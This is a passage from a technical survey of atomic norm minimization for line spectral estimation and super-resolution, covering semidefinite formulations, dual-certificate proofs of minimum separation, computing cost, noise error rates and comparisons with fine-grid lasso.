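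For another curve of atoms a(θ), one could require T to satisfy every linear equation that all the matrices a(θ)a(θ)* satisfy. The first half of the proof would still work, so the minimum would never exceed the atomic norm. But T could then be built from vectors that are not on the curve, so the minimum could fall below the atomic norm.

When sinusoids with frequencies between 0 and 1 are sampled at times 0, 1 and √2, the gaps between the times are all different, so the only equations T must satisfy are that it is Hermitian and its diagonal entries are equal. Any vector whose three entries have equal magnitude then counts as an atom in the semidefinite program, whatever its phases.

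No choice of matrices makes a finite semidefinite program exact in this example. Finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities can describe any set that such a program describes. The atoms have equal length, so each is an extreme point of their convex hull. If a finite program described the hull, polynomial conditions would therefore also describe the curve of atoms, which is impossible because e^{i2πf} and e^{i2π√2f} satisfy no polynomial relation.

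The method does extend to curves formed by applying a known linear map to equally spaced sinusoids. The entries of a(θ) are then finite Fourier series in θ, so q is again a trigonometric polynomial. *Line Spectral Estimation Using a G-Filter* (2026) derives a similar program for sinusoids passed through a known filter. For most other families of atoms, the problem remains infinite-dimensional and needs other algorithms.

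Even sinusoids are harder to handle in two dimensions, where each atom has one frequency for the rows of the data and another for the columns. With N₁ × N₂ samples, T has N₁N₂ rows and consists of Toeplitz blocks arranged in a Toeplitz pattern. The shift along each axis gives its own rotation matrix, and reading off pairs of frequencies requires both matrices to have the same eigenvectors. Such a pair of rotations may not exist, so the Vandermonde decomposition can fail, and the obvious program gives only a lower bound on the atomic norm.

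Xu, Cai and colleagues (2013), in *Precise Semidefinite Programming Formulation of Atomic Norm Minimization*, solve the two-dimensional problem through the dual. A nonnegative trigonometric polynomial in two variables may not be a sum of squares of polynomials of the same degree, but a strictly positive one is a sum of squares of polynomials of high enough degree. They therefore pad p with zeros to allow a larger H, and keep enlarging H until the answer is exact.

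The required size is unknown in advance, so they add a test. The user reads the frequency pairs from q, fits weights to the observed samples, and compares the sum of the absolute weights with the dual value. If the two are equal, the answer is optimal. In their example, with eight frequency pairs and 60 observed samples out of 12 × 12, the smallest size was enough. Chi and Ferreira Da Costa report that it usually is in practice. However, the bound is not always tight. *Gridless Chirp Parameter Retrieval via Constrained Two-Dimensional Atomic Norm Minimization* (2025) restricts one of the two parameters and obtains a program that is exact only in some cases.

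### Computing cost

Published estimates of the computation required vary widely. Ferreira Da Costa and Dai put the missing-sample program at about N⁷ operations with standard interior-point software. *Near-Field Channel Estimation and Joint Angle-Range Recovery in XL-MIMO Systems* (2025) uses the general formula N_v²N_s^2.5, where N_v is the number of variables and N_s is the size of the matrix. If both are about N, this is N^4.5. Doubling the number of samples multiplies the work by about 23 under the lower estimate and by 128 under the higher. Chandrasekaran and colleagues wrote in 2010 that general interior-point solvers typically handle only a few hundred variables.

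Two-dimensional problems reach that limit quickly, since even a 32 × 32 array needs a matrix with 1,025 rows. *Living Off the Grid* (2026) estimates the range and angle of radio sources near a large antenna array, and recommends its two-dimensional program only as a benchmark for moderate sizes.

A different solver can speed up the computation without changing the convex problem. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) alternates between updating T, x and t by explicit formulas and replacing M with the nearest positive semidefinite matrix. The second step takes about N³ operations and accounts for most of each iteration's running time. *A Fast Interior Point Method for Atomic Norm Soft Thresholding* (2018) instead tailors an interior-point method to the version of the problem with noisy data. But any method that stores M in full runs out of memory as N grows. For N = 20,000,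 a single copy takes about 6.4 gigabytes.

The fastest recent solvers avoid the large matrix by fixing its rank in advance. *Quotient Manifold Optimization for Spectral Compressed Sensing* (Wang, Huang and Yang, 2025) combines Toeplitz blocks with Hankel blocks, which are constant along the antidiagonals. For a signal with K frequencies, the combined matrix has rank K, so it can be stored as a thin factor with K columns. With fast Fourier transforms, each iteration takes on the order of KN·max(K, log N) operations, compared with the N^4.5 that the paper lists for atomic norm minimization with an interior-point solver. For N = 1,000 and K = 6, these are roughly 6 × 10⁴ and 3 × 10¹³ operations, ignoring constant factors. In tests on signals with six frequencies and 50 to 20,000 samples, the new solver was much faster than the interior-point method.

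The faster method requires the user to supply K, and the problem is no longer convex. Wang and colleagues prove only that the limit points of their iterations are critical points, which may not be the best solution.

*Lifted Restricted Isometry Property and Fast Algorithm for Spectral Compressed Sensing* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for a related method. The method uses only a Hankel matrix and alternates between a gradient step and truncation to rank K. The computation per iteration grows almost linearly with N, and the method provably converges to the true signal from about K·ln K·ln²N random Gaussian measurements. In tests with 127 samples and random frequencies, it recovered signals in many cases where atomic norm minimization failed.

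The theorem has no explicit separation condition, which Wu and colleagues present as an advantage over the atomic norm. However, the guarantee still weakens as frequencies approach each other, because the number of measurements it requires also grows with the square of the Hankel matrix's condition number, which is large when two sinusoids have nearly equal frequencies.

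## How far apart must atoms be to be recovered exactly?

The best-known theorem on this question comes from imaging, where an instrument blurs a row of point sources and the user wants their exact positions. Candès and Fernandez-Granda (2012), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution*, place the atoms at positions t_j on a circle of length one. The data are the Fourier coefficients

y_k = Σ c_j e^{−i2πkt_j}, k = −f_c, …, f_c,

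where the cut-off frequency f_c is the highest frequency that passes through the instrument. Apart from the sign in the exponent, this is the problem of estimating tones from N = 2f_c + 1 samples, with positions in the role of frequencies. Numbering the samples from −f_c instead of 0 changes only the phases of the weights. For tones, 1/f_c is therefore about two Fourier bins.

The separation Δ is the smallest distance between any two atoms in the signal, measured around the circle, so positions 0.95 and 0.05 are 0.1 apart. The theorem states that if Δ ≥ 2/f_c and f_c ≥ 128, the measure with the smallest total variation among those that match the data is exactly the true one. If the weights are real, a separation of 1.87/f_c is enough. Fernandez-Granda (2015), in *Super-Resolution of Point Sources via Convex Programming*, lowered the requirement to 1.26/f_c for both real and complex weights,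 but the proof needs f_c ≥ 1,000, which means at least 2,001 samples. For tones, 2/f_c is about four bins and 1.26/f_c is about two and a half.

The minimum values of f_c come from numerical estimates in the proofs, and the method also works below them. Candès and Fernandez-Granda tested cut-offs f_c of 25, 50, 75 and 100, using 100 random signals for each, with atoms at least 2/f_c apart. The average error in position was below 10⁻⁸ at every cut-off.

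Neither theorem restricts the sizes of the weights, so a weak atom can be recovered exactly even when the side lobes of a strong one hide it. At a separation of 2/f_c, about N/4 atoms fit on the circle, which is half the general limit of N/2 for any method. With 1,000 measurements and a grid of 20,000 points, the theorem covers 250 atoms, whereas an improved version of the coherence condition covers at most three.

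In two dimensions, Candès and Fernandez-Granda prove that atoms with real weights are recovered exactly if they are at least 2.38/f_c apart, where the distance between two points is the larger of their two coordinate differences. *Two-Dimensional Super-Resolution via Convex Relaxation* (2017) says this theorem requires a cut-off of at least 512, and proves a milder condition for cut-offs of at least 2,000.

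### Building the certificate

Both proofs construct a dual certificate, here a trigonometric polynomial q(t) with no frequency above f_c. At each atom t_j, q must match the phase v_j = c_j/|c_j|. Because the theorem allows any weights c_j, the construction has to work for every choice of these phases.

A natural first attempt is to place a bump of height v_j at each atom and add the bumps. The Dirichlet kernel with cut-off f_c is the narrowest candidate, but its tails decay only as 1/distance, so the tails from many evenly spaced atoms can add up like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit.

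Candès and Fernandez-Granda instead raise a Dirichlet kernel with cut-off f_c/4 to the fourth power. Multiplying kernels adds their cut-offs, so the result K(t) still contains no frequency above f_c. Its tails shrink like 1/distance⁴, but its central peak is about four times as wide as that of the full Dirichlet kernel, with the first zero about 2/f_c from the centre.

Bumps alone are still not enough. The tails of the neighbours tilt q slightly at each atom, so q passes through the right value with a nonzero slope, and its magnitude rises above 1 on one side. To remove the tilt, the proof adds a multiple of the derivative K′ at each atom:

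q(t) = Σ α_j K(t − t_j) + β_j K′(t − t_j).

K′ is zero at its own atom but has a steep slope there, so it corrects the slope of q without changing q's value at that atom. The coefficients must satisfy q(t_j) = v_j and q′(t_j) = 0 at every atom, which gives two linear equations for the two unknown coefficients per atom.

If the atoms were so far apart that the tails vanished, the solution to these equations would be α_j = v_j and β_j = 0. At a separation of 2/f_c, the other bumps together add at most 0.0063 to the value at any atom, compared with 1 from its own bump. In the equations for the slopes, the other atoms contribute at most 1.05f_c², compared with at least 3.29f_c² from the atom itself. The terms that link values and slopes are also small. The equations therefore have a unique solution, with each α_j within 0.009 of v_j and each β_j no larger than 0.033/f_c.

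The proof must still show that |q| < 1 between the atoms. Within 0.165/f_c of an atom, the second derivative of |q| is negative, so |q| falls from its peak value of 1. From there to the midpoint between two atoms, the proof bounds |q| by the sum of the absolute values of its terms, which stays below 1. Using absolute values throughout makes the argument valid even for the worst possible phases, but it ignores cancellation between terms, which is one reason the constant is not the best possible.

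Fernandez-Granda keeps this plan but replaces the kernel with the product of three Dirichlet kernels with cut-offs of 0.247f_c, 0.339f_c and 0.414f_c. The new kernel has a sharper peak, with a curvature of about 4.57f_c² instead of 3.29f_c², but its tails decay more slowly. At a separation of 1.26/f_c, the other atoms contribute up to 0.019 to each value and up to 1.9f_c² to each slope equation. The sharper peak can still outweigh these contributions, but the margins are so thin that the last step relies on a computer to evaluate the bound on |q| at steps of one millionth of 1/f_c.

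### Two close atoms with opposite signs

Suppose one atom has weight 1 and a nearby atom has weight −1. The certificate must then fall from 1 to −1 over the distance between them. A polynomial with cut-off f_c and magnitude at most 1 has a slope of at most 2πf_c (Bernstein's inequality), so the atoms must be at least 1/(πf_c) apart. *A Tight Converse to the Spectral Resolution Limit via Convex Programming* (Ferreira Da Costa and Dai, 2018) gives this limit as a consequence of an earlier theorem by Gongguo Tang that applies to many kinds of atoms.

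A sharper argument is that q is flat at its maximum and cannot fall from it faster than cos(2πf_c t), which needs a distance of 1/(2f_c) to reach −1. Duval and Peyré conclude in *Exact Support Recovery for Sparse Spikes Deconvolution* that no solution of the BLASSO contains two atoms of opposite sign less than 1/(2f_c) apart, whatever the data and the noise.

Suppose f_c = 50 and two atoms with weights 1 and −1 are 1/200 apart, half the limit. The data also equal a combination of 100 atoms with alternating signs, spaced 1/100 apart around the whole circle. A sine wave of frequency f_c, centred between the two true atoms, reaches 1 or −1 with the matching sign at exactly these 100 positions, so it is a certificate for the combination. The combination has a total weight of 2 sin(π/4) ≈ 1.41, compared with 2 for the true pair, so the method returns it instead. Two of its atoms have weights of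 about 0.6 and −0.6 and are twice as far apart as the true ones. The other 98 have smaller weights. None of the 100 is at a true position, even though the data contain no noise.

Duval and Peyré also give an example where recovery fails for three atoms spaced exactly 1/(2f_c) apart, with weights 1, 1 and −1. The only candidate certificate that can fall from 1 to −1 between the last two atoms is cos(2πf_c t), with t measured from the middle atom. But it equals −1 at the first atom, where it should be 1.

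With more atoms, recovery can fail at about twice this distance. Ferreira Da Costa and Dai prove that for any δ > 2 and any sufficiently large f_c, the method fails to recover some signal with separation 1/f_c − δ/f_c². Their proof is by contradiction. If every choice of phases had a certificate, averaging certificates for different phases would give a polynomial that equals 1 at one chosen atom and 0 at all the others, has zero slope at every atom, and never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

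They then place f_c atoms in a row with the spacing above, which leaves a gap slightly more than three spacings wide on the circle. The double zeros at f_c − 1 atoms determine the polynomial up to one free number. For large enough f_c, every such polynomial exceeds 1 inside the gap, so at least one choice of phases has no certificate. The proof does not identify these phases.

The worst-case limit for large f_c is therefore between 1/f_c and 1.26/f_c. Simulations support the conjecture that recovery always works above 1/f_c. Fernandez-Granda tested random positions and signs and found that the method begins to fail near 1/f_c. Candès and Fernandez-Granda searched for difficult signals by choosing positions that made the atoms as nearly dependent as possible, and also concluded that a separation of about 1/f_c is necessary.

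### Positive weights and Prony's method

If all the weights are positive, the certificate never has to change sign, and no separation is needed without noise. Take K atoms at any distinct positions, with K ≤ f_c, and let

q(t) = 1 − sin²(π(t − t₁)) · sin²(π(t − t₂)) · … · sin²(π(t − t_K)).

Each factor adds 1 to the highest frequency, so q has no frequency above K. It equals 1 at every atom and lies between 0 and 1 everywhere else, so it is a valid certificate. Because the K atoms are also linearly independent, the solution is unique. Candès and Fernandez-Granda credit earlier work with proving that 2K + 1 Fourier coefficients are enough for K positive atoms, first on a grid and then on the continuum.

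However, the guarantee is sensitive to noise when the atoms are close. At two positive atoms a distance d apart, any certificate must equal 1 with zero slope, and between them it must fall below 1. Bernstein's inequality, applied to the fourth derivative, shows that it falls by at most (πf_c d)⁴/24 at the midpoint, which is 0.0004 for d = 0.1/f_c. An atom between the two true ones therefore comes very close to satisfying the optimality condition, and a small amount of noise can move the solution there.

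*Super-Resolution of Positive Sources* (Morgenshtern and Candès, 2015) shows that, for positive atoms on a grid, the stability of recovery depends on how many sources can fall within a square of side about 1/f_c, and proves that its convex method is nearly optimal. *A mathematical theory of resolution limits for super-resolution of positive sources* (Liu, He and Ammari, 2022) finds that choosing the sparsest positive solution achieves the best possible order of resolution, which depends on the cut-off, the noise level and the number of sources.

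When there is no noise, the separation condition is a limitation of the convex method, because Prony's method and its successors need neither separation nor positive weights. One of them, the matrix pencil method, builds one matrix from the samples and a second from samples shifted by one position. The shift multiplies each atom's contribution by its own factor e^{i2πf}, up to the sign convention, and the method finds these factors by computing eigenvalues. Moitra (2014), in *Super-resolution, Extremal Functions and the Condition Number of Vandermonde Matrices*, notes that such methods recover K atoms exactly with f_c = K, as long as their frequencies are distinct. They recover the pair with weights 1 and −1 in the example above, where the atomic norm returns 100 wrong atoms.

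With noise, a similar limit applies to every method. Moitra proves that if f_c > 1/Δ + 1, the errors of the matrix pencil method shrink at a polynomial rate as the noise decreases. If f_c < (1 − ε)/Δ, there are two signals, each made of K atoms with separation Δ, that no method can tell apart unless the noise is exponentially small in εK.

The positive half of this result rests on a bound for the condition number κ of the matrix that has the atoms as its columns. With f_c rows,

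κ² ≤ (f_c + 1/Δ − 1) / (f_c − 1/Δ − 1).

For f_c = 100 and atoms 2/f_c apart, κ is at most 1.7, so the atoms are almost as easy to distinguish as orthogonal ones. At a separation of 1.02/f_c, the bound rises to 14, and it no longer applies if the atoms are slightly closer.

Clusters of atoms make the negative half easier to understand. Candès and Fernandez-Granda consider weights on 48 neighbouring grid points, spaced 1/(8f_c) apart. For combinations of weights in a 24-dimensional subspace, the measurements retain less than a ten-millionth of the signal's size. Combinations that almost vanish from the data exist whenever the spacing is below 1/(2f_c) and the cluster is long enough. A nearly invisible cluster of this kind can be split into two signals, one containing every second atom and the other containing the remaining atoms with their signs reversed. The difference between the signals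 is the original cluster, so their data are almost identical, even though the atoms within each signal can be nearly 1/f_c apart. Fernandez-Granda plots two such signals, with almost indistinguishable data, for f_c = 1,000 and a separation of 0.9/f_c.

I think this makes the convex method's need for separation less of a drawback than it first appears. Its proven requirement is at most 26% above the threshold below which signals with many atoms are practically impossible to recover from noisy data. We still need the analysis of noise to determine how large its errors are above the threshold.

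For only two atoms, the limit depends on the noise level and the atoms' phases. *Two-Point Resolution in Spectral Super-Resolution* (2026) studies when every two-atom signal that fits the noisy data must have its atoms within d/2 of the true ones, where d is the true separation. A central inequality in the proof compares the ratio of noise to the weaker weight with a quantity that depends on d. For small d, this quantity shrinks like d³ if the two phases are equal or opposite, and only like d² otherwise. Close atoms should therefore be easier to separate if their phases differ by, for example, 90 degrees. Opposite signs appear to be no worse than equal signs by this measure, although they make a large difference to the atomic norm.

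Several signals with shared positions can also help, as in Chi's simulations. Fernandez-Granda repeated the simulations for the group version of the method and found that the separation at which recovery fails decreases as the number of signals grows, levelling off at 1/(2f_c). Extra signals help because the certificate becomes a vector, which has more freedom to change from one required value to the next. Below 1/(2f_c), a signal can nearly vanish from the data, so more signals of the same kind help little.

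### Recovery from random samples

The results so far assume that all N samples are available. Tang and colleagues consider a random subset of m samples, with every subset of that size equally likely. They assume that the phases of the K weights are independent and uniformly random, and that the separation is at least 1/⌊(N − 1)/4⌋, or about 4/N. Atomic norm minimization then recovers the missing samples and the frequencies with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

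m ≥ C · max{log²(N/δ), K log(K/δ) log(N/δ)}.

The theorem does not specify the constant C, so it shows how m must grow but not how many samples are needed. Apart from logarithmic factors, m is proportional to the number of atoms. For K = 10 and δ = 0.01, increasing N from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the required m by only 20%.

Random sampling improves resolution. With a hundred consecutive samples, atoms would have to be about 4/100 apart for the same kind of guarantee. With a hundred samples spread at random over 1,000 positions, they need to be only about 4/1,000 apart, if a hundred samples are enough for the number of atoms present.

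The proof again builds a certificate from a kernel and its derivative, but the certificate may now use only the observed samples. The kernel is therefore random, and Tang and colleagues show that it stays close to its average with high probability. The random phases keep the remaining errors from adding up. The theorem allows any phase distribution that is symmetric on the unit circle, but it does not cover phases chosen to cause failure.

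Fernandez-Granda states that the sharper kernel reduces the required separation here too, to 1.26/f_c, or about 2.5/N. In their simulations, Tang and colleagues put the critical separation at about 1/N, half the 1/f_c that Fernandez-Granda found with complete data. The two sets of experiments used different random signals, and neither tested the worst case. Ferreira Da Costa and Dai's counterexamples rule out 1/N as a guarantee for arbitrary phases.

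### Measuring distance between other kinds of atoms

For sinusoids, a difference of 0.01 in frequency means the same thing everywhere on the circle. This is because the inner product of two atoms depends only on the difference between their parameters. Most other dictionaries lack this property. Suppose that the atoms are decaying exponentials e^{−θs}, observed over all times s ≥ 0 and scaled to length one. The inner product of the atoms with decay rates θ and θ′ is

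2√(θθ′) / (θ + θ′).

This is 0.94 for rates 1 and 2, and 0.99999 for rates 100 and 101. Both pairs differ by 1, so a separation condition on θ′ − θ would not distinguish them.

Poon, Keriven and Peyré, in *The geometry of off-the-grid compressed sensing* (2018), measure the distance with the Fisher metric instead. For real atoms of length one, this is the length of the path that the atom traces as the parameter moves from θ to θ′:

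d(θ, θ′) = ∫ ‖a′(u)‖ du, with u running from θ to θ′.

If θ has several components, the distance is the length of the shortest such path. The name comes from statistics. Under Gaussian noise, ‖a′(θ)‖² is proportional to the Fisher information, which describes how precisely the data determine θ. The distance is large where a small change in the parameter changes the signal a lot. Describing the atoms with a different parameter, such as log θ, does not change the distance.

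For the exponentials, the distance is ½|log(θ′/θ)|, so rates 1 and 2 are as far apart as rates 100 and 200. For centred sinusoids with a large cut-off, the distance is about 3.63f_c times the difference in frequency, so the new measure only rescales the old one. The condition Δ ≥ 2/f_c becomes a distance of at least 7.3, and Δ ≥ 1.26/f_c becomes at least 4.6.

The same certificate construction works with the inner product ⟨a(θ), a(θ′)⟩ as the kernel and derivatives taken with respect to the new metric. The kernel must be sharply curved at its peak and small beyond some distance, which becomes the required separation. In *The geometry of off-the-grid compressed sensing*, the number of random measurements grows in proportion to the number of atoms, up to logarithmic factors, as it does for sinusoids. It also grows with the number of components of θ.

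Distance along the curve is therefore not enough, because the inner products must also become small. On the unit circle in a plane, the Fisher distance is the angle between two atoms and the kernel is the cosine of that angle, which returns to a magnitude of 1 at 180°. So no separation condition of this kind can rule out failures like the earlier one, in which atoms at 0° and 90° merged into one.

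## How do gridless methods behave under noise, and is a fine grid just as good?

With noisy data, no method can return the exact frequencies, so we ask how large the errors are. The data are y = x + w, where x is a sum of K sinusoids in N samples and w is random noise with variance σ² in each sample. A user may want a clean copy of x, the frequencies of the sinusoids, or just their number K, and a method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

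Bhaskar, Tang and Recht (2012), in *Atomic norm denoising with applications to line spectral estimation*, estimate the clean signal by solving

minimize ½‖y − z‖² + λ‖z‖_𝒜 over z.

This is the BLASSO with the signal z as the unknown instead of the measure.

### Choosing λ from the noise

If the data contain only noise w, the right answer is zero. The solution is zero exactly when no atom's correlation with w exceeds λ. So λ should be at least the largest correlation between w and any atom, which is the dual norm of w.

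For complex Gaussian noise, the correlation with one unit-norm atom is typically about σ, and the largest among the N orthogonal Fourier atoms is about σ√(ln N). The continuum contains infinitely many more atoms, but neighbouring ones are so similar that the maximum rises only a little. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that its expected value lies between

σ√(ln N − ½ ln(4π ln N)) and σ(1 + 1/ln N)√(ln N + ln(4π ln N)).

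For N = 100, these are 1.6σ and 3.6σ. They use the upper value as λ, so the user has to know or estimate σ but not the number of atoms.

### Error rates with and without separation

Let x̂ be the solution and r = y − x̂ the part of the data it leaves unexplained. By the optimality conditions, r has a correlation of at most λ with every atom, and ⟨x̂, r⟩ = λ‖x̂‖_𝒜. Since x̂ − x = w − r, taking real parts gives

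‖x̂ − x‖² = ⟨x̂, w⟩ − ⟨x̂, r⟩ + ⟨x, r⟩ − ⟨x, w⟩.

If λ is at least the dual norm of the noise, the first term is at most λ‖x̂‖_𝒜, and the second term cancels that bound. Each of the other two terms is at most λ‖x‖_𝒜, so the squared error is at most 2λ‖x‖_𝒜. The last term averages to zero over the noise, so Bhaskar and colleagues bound the expected squared error by λ‖x‖_𝒜.

This argument works for any set of atoms and requires no separation. For tones with amplitudes b_k in each sample, it gives a mean squared error per sample of roughly

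σ√(ln N / N) · Σ|b_k|.

For five tones of amplitude 1 in 1,000 samples with σ = 1, the error bound is about 0.42, compared with an error of 1 for the raw noisy data. Halving the bound takes about four times as many samples.

The error falls much faster if the frequencies are far enough apart. Tang, Bhaskar and Recht (2013), in *Near Minimax Line Spectral Estimation*, assume a separation above 4/N and more than 256 samples, and set λ to a constant multiple of σ√(ln N). With high probability, the error per sample is then at most a constant times

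σ²K ln N / N.

In the example this expression equals 0.035, though the theorem's bound also includes an unspecified constant factor. Fitting only the weights, with the frequencies already known, would give an error of about σ²K/N, or 0.005. The bound no longer depends on the amplitudes, and doubling the number of samples roughly halves it.

Separation helps because it guarantees a dual certificate that falls off quadratically around the true atoms and stays clearly below 1 elsewhere. The squared error is at most the largest correlation between x̂ − x and any atom, multiplied by the total weight needed to build x̂ − x from atoms. The first factor is at most 3λ with high probability. The second can be as large as the total weight of the signal without separation, but the certificate prevents the solution from putting much weight far from the true atoms. Near each true atom, the estimated weight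 mostly cancels the true weight. The second factor is then of order Kλ, so the squared error is of order Kλ².

No method can do much better. Tang and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of any estimator is at least a constant times σ²K ln(N/4K)/N. Their proof considers only signals whose frequencies lie on a grid with spacing 4/N, where the atoms are orthogonal, so a known lower bound for sparse estimation with a finite list of atoms applies.

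Tang and colleagues also bound the errors in the frequencies. The total amplitude that the method assigns to frequencies more than 0.16/N from every true one is at most a constant times σK√(ln N / N). Every tone with an amplitude above twice this bound has an estimated frequency within a fixed multiple of 1/N of its true one. They expect the condition on the amplitudes should not depend on K, and in practice they rarely saw spurious frequencies far from the true ones.

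Similar results hold for other dictionaries. *Off-the-grid learning of sparse mixtures from a continuous dictionary* (Butucea, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) considers atoms a(θ) with one real parameter and Gaussian noise that may be correlated. With high probability, the error in the reconstructed signal matches the lasso's rate in ordinary linear regression, up to logarithmic factors. The paper also proves rates for the weights and for the parameters θ. The results assume that suitable certificates exist, and the paper gives a minimum separation that is enough to construct them.

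### Simulations

Bhaskar and colleagues compared atomic norm denoising with the lasso on a fine grid and with three classical methods: MUSIC, the matrix pencil, and Cadzow's method, which alternates between finding the nearest low-rank matrix and the nearest Toeplitz matrix. They used N = 64, 128 or 256 samples and N/16, N/8 or N/4 random frequencies at least 1/(2N) apart, with random amplitudes and phases. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the signal, to 20 decibels, where the signal has a hundred times the power of the noise. They averaged ten trials for each of the 63 combinations of these settings.

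The classical methods received the true number of frequencies, while the two sparse methods had to estimate the noise level from the data. After finding the frequencies, the sparse methods refitted the weights by least squares to remove the shrinkage caused by λ. Atomic norm denoising still had the lowest mean squared error overall, followed by the gridded lasso. At 0 decibels and below, all the methods performed about equally. Cadzow's method became much worse when its assumed number of frequencies was off by even one.

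Tang and colleagues repeated the design with 20 trials and measured errors in the frequencies and weights instead. They compared the atomic norm only with MUSIC and Cadzow's method. The atomic norm did best on all three of their measures. Its margin was substantial for the spurious amplitude far from any true frequency and for the weighted error in position.

These experiments do not test the fast rate, because none of them meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires more than 256 samples and a separation above 4/N, eight times the minimum in the experiments. N/4 frequencies that far apart would not fit on the circle. The simulations are evidence that the method also works well in harder cases than the theorem covers. *Approximate Support Recovery of Atomic Line Spectral Estimation* (2016) varied the distance between two frequencies and found that the atomic norm always outperformed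 MUSIC, by a wider margin when the frequencies were closer.

### Noise grows with the resolution

A small error in the reconstructed samples can still hide a large error in the fine detail, because the samples contain no frequencies above f_c. Candès and Fernandez-Granda (2012), in *Super-Resolution from Noisy Data*, measure how quickly the error grows at finer scales. They minimize the total variation of the measure while allowing a misfit of at most δ, the size of the noise. They then blur both the estimate and the truth with a kernel that keeps frequencies up to some higher limit f_hi, and integrate the absolute difference. If the atoms are at least 2/f_c apart, this error is at most

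C · (f_hi/f_c)² · δ,

where C is a constant. Doubling the resolution therefore makes the bound four times as large, and a tenfold increase makes it a hundred times as large.

The square comes from the shape of the certificate, which at a small distance d from a true atom is below 1 by at least a constant times (f_c d)². Slightly misplaced weight is therefore hard to rule out. The proof shows that if each piece of misplaced weight is multiplied by its (f_c d)², the sum is at most a constant times δ. This bound allows the weight that is off by 1/f_hi or more to be as large as a constant times (f_hi/f_c)²δ.

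This worst-case bound holds for any noise of size at most δ. Candès and Fernandez-Granda also prove a version for Gaussian noise with the same quadratic growth. In their numerical example, with 81 Fourier coefficients and a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 decibels, the estimated positions and weights are very precise, but the solution also contains a few small spikes that are not in the signal. These spikes hardly affect the reconstruction, but they make the number of atoms wrong.

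### When the number of atoms stays correct

*Exact Support Recovery for Sparse Spikes Deconvolution* gives a condition under which the BLASSO returns exactly the right number of atoms. The condition applies to the certificate for the noiseless problem whose vector p has the smallest norm. Its function q must be below 1 in magnitude everywhere except at the true atoms, where its second derivative must be nonzero. If this condition holds, λ is small enough, and the noise is small compared with λ, the solution has one atom near each true one, with the correct sign, and no others. When λ is proportional to the length of the noise vector, ‖w‖, the errors in the positions and weights are at most proportional to ‖w‖.

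The proof bounds how much noise changes the certificate. Adding w to the data changes the vector p of the BLASSO by at most ‖w‖/λ. If this ratio and λ are both small, the new q and its second derivative stay close to those of the noiseless certificate. So q is still curved near each true atom and can reach its maximum only once there, and it stays below 1 elsewhere.

To check the condition, one solves a linear system for the smallest p whose q has the right sign and zero slope at every atom. The condition holds if this q stays below 1 between the atoms and has nonzero curvature at them. In one example with f_c = 6 and three equally spaced atoms, q is valid at separations of 0.8/f_c and 0.7/f_c but exceeds 1 at 0.6/f_c. At that separation, the true atoms still solve the noiseless problem, but as λ increases from zero, the solution no longer keeps exactly three atoms that move smoothly away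 from the true ones.

The number of recovered atoms also depends on λ. The same paper varies λ for three atoms spaced 0.7/f_c apart, with f_c = 10. When λ is too small for the noise, spurious atoms appear, and when it is too large, true atoms disappear. For values in between, the solution has the correct number of atoms.

The λ used for denoising is probably too small for this theorem. With unit-norm atoms, the proof requires λ to be at least 2‖w‖, and ‖w‖ is about σ√N for random noise, while the denoising λ grows only like σ√(ln N). The theorem covers the worst noise of a given norm, so a smaller λ may still give the right number of atoms, but this isn't guaranteed. *When atomic norm meets the G-filter* (Zhu and Tang, 2024) combines the atomic norm with a bank of filters. In simulations, this recovered the number of tones better than the standard method at 0 decibels and above when the filters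 were suitably designed.

### What a fine grid does well

The lasso, which requires a grid, is still the standard way to locate point sources in many kinds of imaging, according to *Super-resolved Lasso* (2023). The main reason to prefer it is speed. In 2012, Bhaskar and colleagues' solver for the semidefinite program took a few minutes for a thousand samples, while the lasso handled thousands of samples in under a second because most of its computation consists of fast Fourier transforms.

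They also prove that little accuracy is lost. Let ‖x‖_P be the atomic norm for a grid of P equally spaced frequencies. Then

(1 − 2πN/P) ‖x‖_P ≤ ‖x‖_𝒜 ≤ ‖x‖_P.

The denoising guarantee that requires no separation between frequencies also holds on a grid, with a bound larger by at most a factor of 1/(1 − 2πN/P). This factor is 1.07 for a grid 100 times finer than the Fourier bins and 2.7 for one 10 times finer.

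The true loss is smaller because a certificate function cannot fall from its maximum faster than a cosine of frequency f_c, and some grid point is always within 1/(2P) of the maximum. This improves the factor to 1/cos(πN/(2P)), which is 1.08 for a grid four times finer than the bins and 1.012 for one ten times finer.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a tone midway between two points of the ten-times finer grid leaves about 9% of its length unexplained, because that calculation used only the nearest atom. The best combination of the two neighbours leaves only about 0.4%. High coherence between neighbours does not hurt the reconstruction, because it makes no difference how the weight is divided between two nearly identical atoms.

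Bhaskar and colleagues tested the lasso in simulations with grids of 1,024 to 32,768 points. Its error fell as the grid became finer, but each refinement helped less than the one before. Refinement helped most when the noise was low, because the grid then caused a larger share of the error.

As the grid gets finer, the estimated measure also converges to the gridless solution. Duval and Peyré (2015), in *Sparse Spikes Deconvolution on Thin Grids*, credit earlier work with proving this and giving a rate. Tang, Bhaskar and Recht (2013) offer the practical advice to "just discretize" in the subtitle of *Sparse recovery over continuous dictionaries*. However, convergence of measures means that the weight ends up in the right places, and the number of atoms can still be wrong. For example, two atoms of weight ½ that move ever closer together converge to a single atom of weight 1, even though there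 are two at every step.

### One atom returns as two neighbours

This is what usually happens on a fine grid. Duval and Peyré consider true atoms that lie exactly on grid points, which should be the easiest case. They prove that, under a condition on the signal, each atom is recovered as two when the noise is small, one at the true position and one at a neighbouring grid point, both with the correct sign. This happens however small the noise is. Refining the grid only moves the two closer together, and the extra atom stays on the same side.

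On the continuum, the certificate q must have zero slope at each atom, but on a grid, its magnitude only has to stay at or below 1 at the grid points. The certificate with the smallest norm passes through 1 at the true atom with a nonzero slope, rises slightly above 1 between the grid points, and returns to 1 at the neighbouring grid point. The lasso can then put weight on both points.

When a signal has several atoms, a positive λ usually shifts the BLASSO's atoms slightly from their true positions. The lasso cannot move an atom by less than a grid step, so it approximates the shift by splitting the weight between two grid points. A single noiseless tone on a grid point is an exception, because its certificate is already flat there and the lasso returns one atom.

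The result holds only if λ is at most proportional to the grid spacing, so it covers a smaller range of λ as the grid becomes finer. For larger λ, *Sparse Regularization on Thin Grids I* still identifies when the recovered atoms stay close to the true ones under small noise.

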